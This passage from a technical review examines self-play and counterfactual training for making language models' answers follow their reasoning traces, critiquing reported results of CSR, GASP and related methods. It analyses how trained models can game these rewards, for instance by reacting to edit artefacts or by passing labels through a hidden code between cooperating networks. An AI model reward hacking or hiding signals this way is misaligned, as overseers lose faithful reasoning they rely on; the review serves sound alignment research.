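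| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 22.4% | 61.2% | 85.1% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 25.1% | 59.8% | 84.6% |
| ProofWriter (formal deduction) | 19.8% | 58.3% | 82.3% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 18.5% | 56.7% | 79.2% |

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.3% to 80.5% on GSM8K. Two or three edits per trace worked slightly better than one, but even a single learned edit gave a sensitivity of 82.3% on GSM8K, so the advantage over random swaps can't come from the number of edits. The weight $\lambda$ mattered much more. At 0.1, sensitivity was only 45.2%. Beyond 0.6, sensitivity and accuracy both declined, even though a larger weight rewards sensitivity more strongly.

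Akter and colleagues summarise CSR's gain as up to 70 points over both ordinary fine-tuning and process supervision, which trains a model on correct worked steps. That is misleading for process supervision, which trailed CSR by 30 to 33 points on all three datasets in the first version. On GSM8K, process supervision reached 55.7% and CSR 88.6%.

The comparison between random and learned edits is the main evidence that an editor is worth training, but the two versions of the paper seem to contradict each other on it. The first version had no editor. With one random swap per trace, it reported a sensitivity of 85.1% and an accuracy of 80.5% for the 13-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The second version gives the same two figures for the learned editor, and puts random swaps at 61.2%. The sensitivity of the ordinarily fine-tuned model also rose from 15.7% to 22.4% between versions, though its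 accuracy stayed at 81.3%.

At least one version probably attaches the figures to the wrong method, because a new method would be very unlikely to reproduce both to the decimal, especially as the researchers also halved the learning rate between versions. If the first version is right, random swaps work as well as the editor, and the 24-point gain in the table disappears.

### New kinds of edit and new datasets

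The best evidence for genuine dependence comes from edits that the responder never met in training. The researchers trained it on one kind of edit and tested it on another within the same dataset:

| Dataset | Edits in training | Edits in the test | Ordinary fine-tuning | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | arithmetic signs | comparison signs | 12.3% | 71.4% |
| GSM8K | arithmetic signs | quantifiers ("all", "some") | 8.7% | 64.2% |
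| HotpotQA | names of entities | time words ("before", "after") | 15.6% | 76.8% |
| HotpotQA | names of entities | causal connectives | 18.2% | 73.5% |

This result makes it unlikely that the responder merely memorised that a plus sign might have replaced a minus sign. Shihab and colleagues go further and take it as strong evidence that the model has learnt general principles of faithfulness. But the new edits, like the old ones, replace a word or symbol and leave the surrounding text unchanged, so a responder that reacts to the resulting contradiction would do well on both.

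The quantifier result is also hard to interpret. Changing "all" to "some" often doesn't change the calculation in a word problem, and in those cases an answer that followed from the reasoning should stay the same. Whether 64.2% is a good score depends on how many of the edits broke the argument.

Sensitivity fell more when the researchers moved the trained model to a new dataset. A responder trained on GSM8K scored 51.7% on the algebra problems of AQuA and 49.3% on SVAMP. In question answering, moving from HotpotQA to Natural Questions gave 41.2%, and in logic, moving from ProofWriter to LogicNLI gave 38.7%. All four scores are 17 to 21 points above ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the sensitivity transferred. But it fell by more than 35 points on SVAMP, whose short word problems use the same four arithmetic operations as GSM8K and are mostly easier. That would be strange if the responder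 had learnt to base its answers on the arithmetic in its trace, and it suggests that much of the learned reaction depends on how GSM8K traces look.

Akter and colleagues also say that CSR transfers across model families with 94.2 to 96.7% success. They applied the same training tools, the operator lists and verifiers, to other models and found that they still worked. This doesn't mean that a responder kept its sensitivity in a new setting.

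The method works less well where operators are vague. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, a hand-made list of 47 operators gave a sensitivity of 67.3%, and a list compiled by a classifier gave 58.9%. In a pilot study on Natural Questions, in which the model could look up documents, CSR raised sensitivity from 18.3% to only 34.9%.

### What a changed answer proves

Counterfactual outcome sensitivity is close to what CSR maximises. The loss pushes apart the answer distributions before and after an edit, and the score counts how often the most likely answer changes. The paper's first version states that the score uses "the same type of intervention used during CSR training". A high score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not why the answer changed. The researchers also tried a loss that pushed the responder towards complete uncertainty after an edit. This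 also raised sensitivity effectively but reduced accuracy more, and a model that becomes uncertain hasn't followed the edited reasoning to an answer.

An example in both versions shows how much we can't learn from the score. Jessie has 20 dollars and buys 4 packs of crayons for 2 dollars each. The reasoning trace ends with 20 − 8 = 12 dollars left, and the edit changes this to 20 + 8 = 12. The model still answers 12 after ordinary fine-tuning, but answers 28 after CSR.

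The researchers conclude that the first model ignores its reasoning. But the edited trace still gives 12 as its result, so a model that copied the result from the last line, as the small models in Garcia's study did, would also answer 12, and so would a careful reader who noticed the wrong sign. The CSR model's 28 does follow from the altered step, which is how model B behaves. However, an answer of 35 would have counted equally towards the score, so a high average can't show how often the responder follows the altered step.

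The edit in the example also leaves an artefact, a false equation, because it changes the sign but not the result. A responder could learn to give a different answer whenever it finds a false equation. This takes some arithmetic but no understanding of how the steps lead to the answer.

To test for oversensitivity, the researchers measured how often the answer stayed the same when the trace was paraphrased. In the first version, this rate rose from 78.2% after ordinary fine-tuning to 92.5% after CSR on GSM8K. In the second, answers on HotpotQA stayed the same after irrelevant additions 91.8% of the time. These results rule out a responder that changes its answer after any edit. But a good paraphrase leaves every equation true, so a responder that looks for false equations would also pass the paraphrase test.

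In the second version, Shihab and colleagues also sorted the GSM8K test questions by what the edit altered. When it altered an operator that mattered to the answer, the CSR model changed its answer 89.2% of the time. When it altered something that didn't matter (15.2% of questions), the model still changed its answer 47.3% of the time. The researchers classify these cases as failures of too little sensitivity. But a model whose answers followed from its reasoning should have kept most of its answers in these cases, so the sensitivity is, if anything, too high. The CSR model clearly distinguishes between the two kinds of edit, which the model trained with process supervision hardly did (51.7% and 49.2%). However, the CSR model also seems to react to many edits simply because an edit was made.

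Experiments with weaker verifiers fit the same explanation. The standard verifier for GSM8K was correct for 94.2% of the edits it accepted. With a crude pattern matcher, that fell to 61.3%, so more than a third of the accepted edits hadn't broken the trace, but the loss still trained the responder to change its answer on them. Sensitivity still reached 71.8%. The researchers call this graceful degradation, and it helps anyone without a good verifier. But it also means most of the sensitivity remains when a large part of the training teaches the responder to react to harmless edits.

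### Claims of protection against shortcuts

The second version addresses the worry about shortcuts by comparing four editors and claiming that the learned one produces genuine faithfulness. The comparison grades each editor's resistance to gaming, but only in words. Measuring resistance would have required freezing the responder and training a fresh adversary against it, or at least trying edits designed to exploit patterns in its responses.

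The paper also proves that CSR prevents shortcuts, assuming that the edits don't affect the shortcut, which might be a keyword in the question. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the most worrying case, a responder that looks for signs of editing, because the edits always affect those signs.

The proof has a gap even for the shortcuts it covers. Shihab and colleagues argue that the divergence does not reward strengthening a shortcut that influences both answer distributions equally, but such a shortcut can still increase the divergence. Suppose two possible answers have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 before the edit and 0.50 each after it. The divergence is 0.368. If a shortcut adds one percentage point to the first answer's probability both before and after the edit, the divergence rises to 0.374, so the loss slightly rewards the shortcut.

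The researchers' own list of failures is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. They examined 2,847 failed cases and attributed the largest share, 32.1%, to the model exploiting shortcuts despite the edits. In another 19.3%, the edited trace was so nonsensical that the model dismissed it. A separate analysis of 600 failures uses four different categories, whose shares add up to 116.5%. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the overlap would make the figures hard to use. The researchers also found that CSR works less well on traces with more than eight steps. This would be expected if the model responds mainly to the end of its trace, although long chains are difficult for other reasons too.

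The reported 81.3% accuracy on GSM8K also raises doubt because it is very high for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after ordinary fine-tuning on about 7,500 problems. The first version also reports 75.4% for what appears to be the 7-billion-parameter model. Swaroop and colleagues used FRIT to train Mistral 7B, a newer model of the same size, and it reached 42.6%. The comparison is loose because they used far fewer questions and a different procedure, but a gap of more than 30 points needs explaining.

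Someone with the code could settle most of these questions fairly quickly, including the order of training and the identical figures in the two versions. The researchers promised to release the code once the paper was accepted. The entry for the January 2026 version lists neither code nor a venue, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

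## Generators rewarded for making the responder fail

CSR rewards both its editor and its responder when the answer changes, so they don't compete during training. In adversarial training, the generator is rewarded when the responder gets something wrong. Li and colleagues' Guided Adversarial Self-Play (GASP) works this way, as do two systems from 2025, Self-Play Critic (SPC) and the Critic-Discernment Game. The responder has to reach the correct answer from a corrupted trace in GASP, judge whether a single step is right in SPC, and decide whether a critique of its own solution calls for a revision in the Critic-Discernment Game. All three systems reward the responder for being right despite the generator, which isn't the same as rewarding it for depending on the trace.

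### One model in both roles

Li and colleagues begin with 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and keep only those that the model solves in four attempts out of four, so a wrong answer after a corruption mostly reflects the corruption. Training then follows the loop outlined in the first section. One model serves as both the generator (the "polluter") and the responder (the "agent"), and the generator's reward is 1 minus the responder's reward. The rewritten stretch begins at the start of the trace or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its tokens.

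Training alternates between five updates for the responder's role and five for the generator's. The researchers describe each role as fixed while the other trains. Since the two roles share their weights, that can be literally true only if a saved copy of the model plays the fixed role.

GASP has no separate validity check and relies on the generator's prompt instead. The prompt calls for a light edit that keeps the style, changes existing numbers where there are any, and adds no statement that something is wrong. If the passage contains a simple equation, at least one equation must be false after the edit, so a generator that follows the prompt leaves the same artefact that CSR's sign swaps can leave. The reward doesn't enforce any of these instructions, and the generator could in principle earn it with incoherent text.

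### Why recoveries are too rare to learn from

Both roles learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The responder makes 64 attempts from each corrupted trace. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group has mean reward $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

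Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When all 64 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the model recovers with probability $p$, a group contains at least one recovery with probability $1-(1-p)^{64}$, which is about 6% for $p$ = 0.1%. When a group contains exactly one recovery, that attempt gets an advantage of about 7.9 and each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. The update is therefore noisy, because it depends heavily on what that one attempt contained.

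The measured recovery rates don't fit this explanation very well. Before training, Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, recovered in 13.8% of test cases on problems it could solve. If it had that chance of recovering from every corruption, over 99.99% of groups would contain a recovery. So either recoveries were concentrated on a minority of easy corruptions, or the training corruptions were much harder than the test ones. Either is possible, since training used competition problems and the test used GSM8K.

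The generator also learns mainly when some edits work and others don't. If the responder nearly always fails, nearly every edit gets a reward of 1, and if it nearly always recovers, nearly every edit gets 0. In both cases, the generator can't learn which edits are better.

Li and colleagues get the responder started with *repairs*. They show the model the correct and the corrupted stretch side by side and ask for a continuation of one to four sentences that fixes the mistake, written as if the model had seen only the corrupted version. In the pen-shop example, where the edited trace has 16 pens instead of 18, a repair might read "But 3 × 6 is 18, so take 4 away from 18." Training then makes this text more likely after the corrupted trace alone. With $r$ for the repair and $\pi$ for the probability that the model assigns to it, the responder maximises

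$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \ln \pi(r \mid q,t')$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.07 for most models and falls to zero towards the end of training. Once the model writes such repairs on its own, groups contain recoveries and GRPO can reinforce them. No person or stronger model has to supply the repairs, but this part of the training is ordinary imitation, and its examples are generated with a prompt that reveals where the error is.

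The researchers argue that a model learns more from its own repairs than from GPT-5's, because the expected gain is proportional to the probability the model already assigns to the text. Their derivation assumes that both kinds of repair produce gradients of similar size, but they also warn that unlikely text can cause larger gradient spikes, which would favor GPT-5's repairs. Their measurements support the claim better than the derivation does. Training on GPT-5's repairs changed the model's internal representations more than training on its own repairs did, and it reduced accuracy more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

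### How much co-training contributes

The fullest comparison of GASP's parts covers all of GSM8K, including problems that the model can't reliably solve. For Qwen3-4B, the share of correct answers after a corruption was as follows:

| Training | Correct after corruption |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9% |
| Co-training without repairs | 28.5% |
| Frozen generator | 33.2% |
| Co-training with repairs by GPT-5 | 38.5% |
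| GPT-5 as the generator | 78.0% |
| Full GASP | 81.2% |

The last figure is close to the ceiling, because the trained model solves only 82.9% of GSM8K when nobody corrupts anything.

Self-written repairs clearly matter, since co-training without them reached only 28.5%. It is harder to tell how much co-training contributed, because that depends on what the run with the frozen generator included. Li and colleagues describe that run as GASP without updates to the generator, which suggests that it kept the repairs. If so, updating the generator added 48 points. If the run also dropped the repairs, it should be compared with the 28.5% run, and co-training made the responder slightly worse than a frozen generator did. Li and colleagues also refer to "fixed corruptions" in the frozen-generator run, so the responder may have trained on a set of corruptions that stopped changing.

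Using GPT-5 as the generator, with no training in this experiment, came within about three points of full GASP. A strong generator can apparently provide most of the benefit of co-training. Co-training would then be useful mainly to developers who have no stronger model to use as the generator, including anyone training the strongest model available.

GPT-5 also wrote the test corruptions, which should have favoured the responder trained against GPT-5. Full GASP did slightly better, although its responder had trained only against its own generator. This is fairly good evidence that the responder didn't just memorise patterns in one generator's corruptions. However, the test corruptions had the same form as the training ones, with a rewritten stretch at one of the same four positions in an otherwise correct trace.

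The trained Qwen3-4B recovered much less often from its own errors than from planted ones. It recovered from 98.2% of GPT-5's corruptions on problems it could reliably solve. When asked to revise its own wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, it corrected 9.3%, up from 2.3% before training. A model's own mistakes fall on problems it finds hard, so this rate was bound to be lower. But a gap this large suggests that the model mostly learnt to undo a local edit to a good trace, which is a narrower skill than finding errors in general.

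Some of the published figures also look odd. On recoverability, the four models score 26.3, 19.6, 28.5 and 34.4 without repairs, and 35.5, 26.5, 38.5 and 46.4 with GPT-5's repairs. Each score with repairs is 1.35 times the score without them, to one decimal place. The same holds for all four models on MR-GSM8K, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. The scores are averages over three training runs whose results differed by a point or two, so eight independent measurements would almost never show this pattern. The explanation may be innocent, such as a mistake in compiling the table, but the middle rows deserve little weight until someone checks them against the raw results.

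### An opponent that fell behind

*SPC* uses separate models for the two players. Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and get supervised training before they compete. The "sneaky generator" learns from 13,000 examples to pick one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and to rewrite a correct step so that it contains that error. The critic learns from 21,800 short critiques. *SPC* presents its method as needing no manual labels for individual steps, but this supervised training draws on PRM800K, a large collection of steps that people labelled by hand.

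In each game, a third model, the solver, writes a correct solution, and the generator rewrites one of its steps. The solver then finishes the solution many times from each version. The edit counts as an error only if the solver's success rate is at least 75% from the original step and 0% from the new one. An edit that fails this check counts against the generator and never reaches the critic. Otherwise, the critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the new step, and judges whether the step is correct. The critic earns +1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it, and the generator gets the opposite reward.

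This check is strict, but it measures a step's effect on the solver, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is wrong. It discards a real error if the solver recovers from it even once, and it could accept a true statement that happens to make the solver fail. Still, the generator needs to be penalized for failed edits. Without that penalty, only 12.1% of its edits derailed the solver, compared with 21.5% before any games. The edits that did derail the solver fooled the critic 19.6% of the time, about as often as before.

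After one round of games, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.8% on 3,400 human-labelled steps from the ProcessBench benchmark, half of them wrong. By then the critic (Critic-1) had improved much more than the generator (Sneaky-1), which won only 13.2% of the games between them. For the second round, the researchers initially added these games to the first-round data and trained the critic on the mixture, but its accuracy fell to 72.0%. They suspect overfitting, and argue that a critic learns little from an opponent it nearly always beats.

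They then paired Sneaky-1 with the original critic, Critic-0, and it won 32.5% of the games. They merged the data from these games with the first round's and trained Critic-0 again on the combined set. The resulting Critic-2 reached 77.7%.

A critic can evidently get worse by training against an opponent that is too weak. The drop of almost five points is far larger than the sampling error on 3,400 steps, which is about 0.7 points. The final gain over Critic-1 is only 0.9 points, so the rebalanced round avoided the drop but didn't clearly improve the critic. The opponent may not have been the only difference between the two attempts, since the description of the failed one doesn't mention restarting from Critic-0. Collecting games against an outdated critic, then retraining that critic on everything so far, looks more like building a larger set of hard errors than like two models repeatedly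 adapting to each other.

The average scores also hide large swings in how readily the critic objects. The researchers report separately how many correct steps it accepted and how many wrong steps it caught on two other benchmarks:

| | PRM800K, correct steps accepted | PRM800K, wrong steps caught | DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | DeltaBench, wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-0 | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
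| Critic-1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| Critic-2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On PRM800K, much of the change in the first round came from the critic calling more steps wrong, whether they were or not. DeltaBench contains long traces from reasoning models, which the critic hadn't seen in training. There, after two rounds against a model that specialises in planting errors, the critic accepted more correct steps but caught fewer errors than it did at the start, which is the wrong direction for oversight. *SPC* presents the higher DeltaBench average (60.5%, up from 54.9%) as generalisation to long reasoning, though the whole gain comes from accepting more correct steps.

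### Critiques that are sometimes right

GASP's responder trains only on corrupted traces, so training never penalizes it for distrusting whatever it has just read. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Critic-Discernment Game that penalizes blanket distrust. The responder (the "prover") first solves a problem. If the solution is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake. If it is right, a misleading critic invents one. The prover isn't told which critic it is facing and has to decide whether to revise. The critics challenge the solution through comments and leave the trace itself intact.

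The rewards depend on the first and the final solution. The constant $\eta$ is a bonus for solving the problem at the first attempt:

| First solution | Final solution | Prover's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 + η | 0 (misleading) |
| Right | Wrong | η | 1 (misleading) |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 (helpful) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 (helpful) |

The prover therefore cooperates with the helpful critic and competes against the misleading one. It has to accept some criticism to fix its wrong solutions, but if it accepts all criticism, the misleading critic will make it abandon correct ones.

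How well this works depends on how often each case comes up. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the experiments, solves 85.3% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, so a prover that ignored every critique would be right in about 85% of games on that dataset. Wang and colleagues correct for this by selecting 10,000 training examples each of problems solved at the first attempt, misleading critiques resisted and mistakes corrected. They also give both critics the same prompt, which tells them that the solution is wrong, so that the prover can't recognise the misleading critic by its style. This is a sensible precaution, but the critics then train separately, so their styles could still diverge.

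Training has two rounds. In each, the program collects games, keeps the successful examples for each role and fine-tunes the original models on them. A misleading critique stays in the data only if it fooled the prover in at least three of four attempts, and a helpful one only if it led to a correct revision in at least two of four. The second round also uses the first round's data, which tends to stabilize this kind of training.

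The effect on ordinary problem solving was small. On MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, Llama scored 49.4% before training, 49.0% after one round and 51.7% after two. The researchers attribute the second-round gain to stronger attacks by the trained misleading critic. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose score rose from 55.4% to 57.6% in the first round and then fell to 56.1% in the second. Fine-tuning Llama on its own correct solutions, with the same training budget, gave 50.8% on MATH500 and 87.2% on GSM8K, compared with 86.8% on GSM8K for the game.

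The game helped more with finding mistakes. On MATH500 problems that Llama could usually solve, its accuracy at judging a given step rose from 55.4% to 67.5%. Its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, rose from 64.4 to 71.4 with the game, but only to 67.4 with fine-tuning on correct solutions. The prover never practised judging single steps in this form, so the result suggests that it learnt something about checking solutions that applies outside the game.

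To test whether both critics were necessary, the researchers repeated the training with only one of them. They asked each model to check its answers again, without any critique, and measured the net change in accuracy. All the models had also trained on the same 10,000 examples of self-correction.

| Critics in training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Both | +0.7 | +1.4 |
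| Misleading only | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Helpful only | −1.2 | −0.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training with a single critic makes self-correction worse than it is without the game, because the prover comes to rely on the critic too much or to disregard it. Single-critic training did give worse results on MATH500, but on GSM8K both single-critic versions did slightly better than the model that had not played the game. Training with both critics gave the best result on each test, but most of these differences are small enough that repeating the experiment could change the ranking.

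Games between models from different rounds suggest that both the prover and the misleading critic improved with training. The second-round prover resisted the first-round critic best, and the first-round prover did worst against the second-round critic. Against a misleading critic with little training, the prover's success rate in defending its correct solutions rose from 24.0% to 56.3%, so even after two rounds that critic still won more than 40% of the time.

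The learning algorithm mattered about as much as the game. When the researchers trained on the same games with DPO, MATH500 accuracy fell to 46.0% and the model often repeated itself. PPO, another common reinforcement learning method, gave almost the same single-answer accuracy (51.6%) as the main method, but did worse with a majority vote over 32 answers.

### Whether the generator has to keep learning

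GASP's results don't show whether a generator has to learn or whether a good one that doesn't learn would be enough. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Its generator adds a misleading hint to the question rather than editing the trace. The hint is usually a half-true mathematical claim that suggests a tempting shortcut. As in GASP, a single model is both generator and responder.

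The generator's reward is the responder's success rate without the hint minus its success rate with it, each estimated from eight attempts. If the responder solves a problem seven times without the hint and twice with it, the reward is 0.625. If it solves the problem only once without the hint, the reward can't exceed 0.125. The generator therefore gets little credit for failures that would have happened anyway. GASP achieves this by removing hard problems in advance.

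Zhang and colleagues compared this learning generator with hints that the untrained model or Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, had written before training began. The prewritten hints helped, but progress levelled off sooner, even with Gemini's. The researchers conclude that hints have to adapt to what currently misleads the responder. This is the best evidence that co-training adds something. However, the learning generator also wrote new hints throughout training, while the other runs reused old ones. Testing an untrained generator that kept writing new hints would separate the effect of learning from the effect of new hints. The GASP experiments seem to have included such a generator, GPT-5, and it nearly matched the one that learnt.

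Qwen3-4B's average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.8% to 58.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation reached 52.1%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Resistance to other kinds of distraction improved less evenly. Irrelevant text written by Gemini lowered the original model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 9.4 points and the trained model's by 4.9. Irrelevant sentences in grade-school maths problems lowered both models' scores by about 3 points, even though these problems are closer to the ones used in training.

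Even a generator that learns can run out of useful attacks. Zhang and colleagues remove a problem from training once the responder solves it in every attempt, with and without hints. By step 206, they had removed 3,531 of the 6,853 problems. This saved about a third of the computation, but it also means the generator had no useful attacks left for about half the problems.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) looks more closely at what a generator learns over time. Like *SPC*, it pairs a generator of wrong steps with a model that judges steps, and it alternates between five updates to the generator and five to the judge. The generator earns 1 for an error the judge misses, 0 for an error the judge catches and −1 for a step that is still correct. A set of rules identifies errors by comparing each edit with a reference solution. The published rules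 count an edit as an error only if it changes the result, uses an illegal operation, violates a theorem's conditions and mixes up units all at once, which is presumably a mistake.

One math problem asks for the probability that the second roll of a die is a 2. The die starts with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it doubled every face after an odd roll, an error that readers would notice only if they went back to the question. By step 3,000 it correctly calculated the probability as 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the plain average, 1/4. An odd first roll is half as likely as an even one, so the correct answer is the weighted average, 2/9. A judge that checks only the arithmetic would catch at most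 the first of these errors.

The errors that the judge still missed were ones that the generator rarely produced. The judge accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where the function isn't concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator has difficulty producing errors that violate a theorem's conditions. If they are right, the judge had learnt to catch the errors that the generator makes, and its gaps largely matched the generator's. Consistent with this, a larger generator improved results more than a larger judge did, though the larger model came from an older generation, which makes the comparison less clear.

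Their system also needed extra measures to train well. Half of the judge's training examples were correct steps, and the rest came from both current and earlier generators, so that the judge could still recognise old errors. The researchers also added a bonus for variety in each model's output and an optimiser designed for games. A solver that used the judge's verdicts averaged 85.2% with both additions and 78.4% with neither.

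Two other systems ran into imbalance early. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator of hallucinations against a detector. After a single round, the detector gained little more from the updated generator's output. *TraceForge* (2026) trains a generator to imitate another model's reasoning traces, and a critic to tell the imitations from the real ones. The first critic was smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps it had settled on shortcuts, and the generator could learn nothing from it. The critic had to be at least as large as the generator. The small critic had scored well on held-out pairs of traces, so that ordinary check did not reveal its reliance on shortcuts.

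## What each reward scheme asks for

CSR rewards the responder when its answer changes after an edit, and GASP rewards it when its answer stays correct. Suppose training under either scheme reaches an equilibrium. Real training may never do so, but the assumption separates problems with the rewards from problems with the optimisation. Even in a very small example, a responder at equilibrium can earn the maximum reward without using the reasoning.

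### Four responders and two kinds of edit

In the pen-shop problem from the first section, the trace reads "3 × 6 = 18, then take away 4", and the responder has to supply the answer, 14. The generator can make one of two edits:

- A *conspicuous* edit gives "3 × 6 = 16, then take away 4". It leaves a false equation, and anyone who follows it gets 12.
- A *clean* edit gives "3 × 5 = 15, then take away 4". The arithmetic is correct, so a reader can find the error only by going back to the question. Anyone who follows it gets 11.

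Consider four possible responders, all of which answer 14 when nobody has edited the trace:

- The *follower* calculates its answer from the trace as it stands.
- The *solver* ignores the trace and works from the question.
- The *spotter* looks for false equations. If it finds one, it gives an arbitrary wrong answer, say 9. Otherwise it does the same as the solver.
- The *checker* compares each step with the question, repairs any errors and continues from the repaired trace.

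"Change the answer" pays 1 for any answer other than 14, and "recover" pays 1 for 14:

| Responder | Answers (conspicuous, clean) | Change: conspicuous | Change: clean | Recover: conspicuous | Recover: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 12, 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solver | 14, 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spotter | 9, 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Checker | 14, 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An overseer might reasonably want a follower or a checker, but neither scheme rewards both. The checker gets no reward under "change the answer", although it reads the trace more carefully than any other responder. Under "recover", it gets the same reward as the solver, which doesn't read the trace at all. Adding the two rewards wouldn't help, because they sum to 1 for every responder and every edit, which leaves no signal to train on.

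### When both players gain from a changed answer

Suppose the responder earns 1 for changing its answer and the generator earns 1 for making it change. The follower is then in equilibrium with either edit. The spotter and the conspicuous edit are also an equilibrium, because both players already earn the maximum. The rewards don't favour the follower over the spotter, even though the spotter gets its normal answers from the question and reacts only to a sign of editing.

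CSR's editor has this kind of shared interest with its responder, and its reward formula makes the problem slightly worse. In Akter and colleagues' formula, the editor earns 1 for an edit that breaks the trace, plus 0.1 times the sensitivity, minus 0.05 times the length of the edit. The conspicuous edit changes one number, while the clean edit changes two because 15 has to match 3 × 5. If each changed number adds one to the length and both edits move a follower's answer by 1.84, as in the first section's example, the conspicuous edit earns 1.134 and the clean one 1.084. Against a spotter, the clean edit earns only 0.90. The conspicuous edit therefore earns more against either kind of responder, so the responder rarely sees the clean edits that would expose a spotter.

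Akter and colleagues allow up to three edits in a row and describe changing a name, then adjusting a later sentence to match. That is a clean edit, but the length penalty discourages it.

Rewarding impact raised sensitivity by 12.2 points. The paper attributes this gain to the editor's skill at finding edits that change the answer distribution, but an editor that had learnt to make its edits easy to notice would produce the same gain.

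*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) studies two networks that share a reward. The selector picks a few words from a text, and the predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Both are rewarded for accuracy, in the hope that the selected words will explain the classification. But the selector can classify the text itself and pass the label on in a code, for example by picking a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. The predictor can then be accurate even though the selected words don't explain the classification.

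To prevent this, the researchers added an opponent that tries to predict the label from the words left out. The selector loses reward if the opponent does nearly as well as the predictor, so it has to select the informative words. On beer reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, the results were as follows:

| Selector | Accuracy of the predictor | Selected words that people had also marked as relevant |
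|---|---|---|
| Not told the label | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Not told the label, with opponent | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Given a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Given a predicted label, with opponent | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The selector that was given a predicted label had the highest accuracy and the worst explanations. It chose "looks", "no" and "no" from a negative review that compared the beer to swamp water. Adding the opponent restored most of the explanations' quality and lowered accuracy by about one point. It made little difference for the selector that had no label to pass on.

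CSR's editor is in a similar position to the selector with a label, because it makes the edit itself and is rewarded if the responder notices. The editor and responder could settle on an unintended code, such as the editor always breaking the last equation. A comparable safeguard, which CSR lacks, would be a third model that tries to identify edited traces from surface signs alone, with a penalty for the editor when that model succeeds.

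### A generator that gains when the answer stays the same

If the generator earns 1 for breaking the reasoning while leaving the answer at 14, the spotter is no longer an equilibrium strategy in the small game, and only the follower remains one. Against a spotter, the generator switches to the clean edit, and the responder's reward falls to 0. A follower earns 1 against both edits. Mixing the two strategies isn't an equilibrium either, because the generator would use clean edits and the responder would do better by always following.

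The equilibrium is weak, though. Once the responder follows every trace, the generator gets no reward from either clean or conspicuous edits, so the reward no longer favors clean ones. If the generator drifts back to conspicuous edits, the spotter again scores as well as the follower.

It also depends on which edits are possible. The generator could write "3 × 5 = 15, then take away 1". Both numbers contradict the question, but the errors cancel, and anyone who follows the trace gets 14. A generator rewarded for leaving the answer unchanged would earn its reward even when the responder followed the trace, as the training was meant to teach, so this reward encourages cancelling errors. The validity check therefore has to establish that the edited trace leads to a different answer, not just that it contains a broken step. The Self-Play Critic's check would reject this edit because it requires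 that no attempt reaches the correct answer from the altered step.

Even with that fixed, "change the answer" can't reliably produce a follower. A responder could compare the trace with the question, as the checker does, and answer 9 whenever it finds a mistake. It would get a reward of 1 against every edit so far, including the cancelling one. Clean edits wouldn't prevent this, because the responder doesn't rely on artefacts. Its answer changes with the content of the trace but doesn't follow from it, much like model C's in the first section.

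Rewarding only the answer that the edited trace supports rules out this responder, since it would have to say 12 or 11 to be rewarded. FRODO does this, and so does *SCOTT* (2023), which trains a small student model on explanations from a larger teacher. The teacher is given a randomly chosen wrong answer and writes an explanation for it as though it were correct. The student then learns to give that wrong answer when it reads the explanation. The trainer knows which answer the explanation should support because the teacher was given that answer. With a learned generator, somebody would have to work out the answer from the edited trace, which is easy for arithmetic but may be impossible for an open-ended argument.

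*SCOTT* also puts the keyword "Factual" or "Counterfactual" in front of each example so that the student isn't confused about its task. Because the keyword always identifies the type of example, the student could learn to follow the explanation only when the keyword is "Counterfactual" and to answer from the question otherwise. To rule that out, one would have to give the trained student a counterfactual explanation labelled "Factual".

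### Recovery and solving afresh

If the responder is rewarded for recovery and the generator earns 1 when the responder fails, as in GASP, the follower and the spotter are no longer in equilibrium with any edit. The solver and the checker both are, and the generator's reward doesn't distinguish them because it is zero against either.

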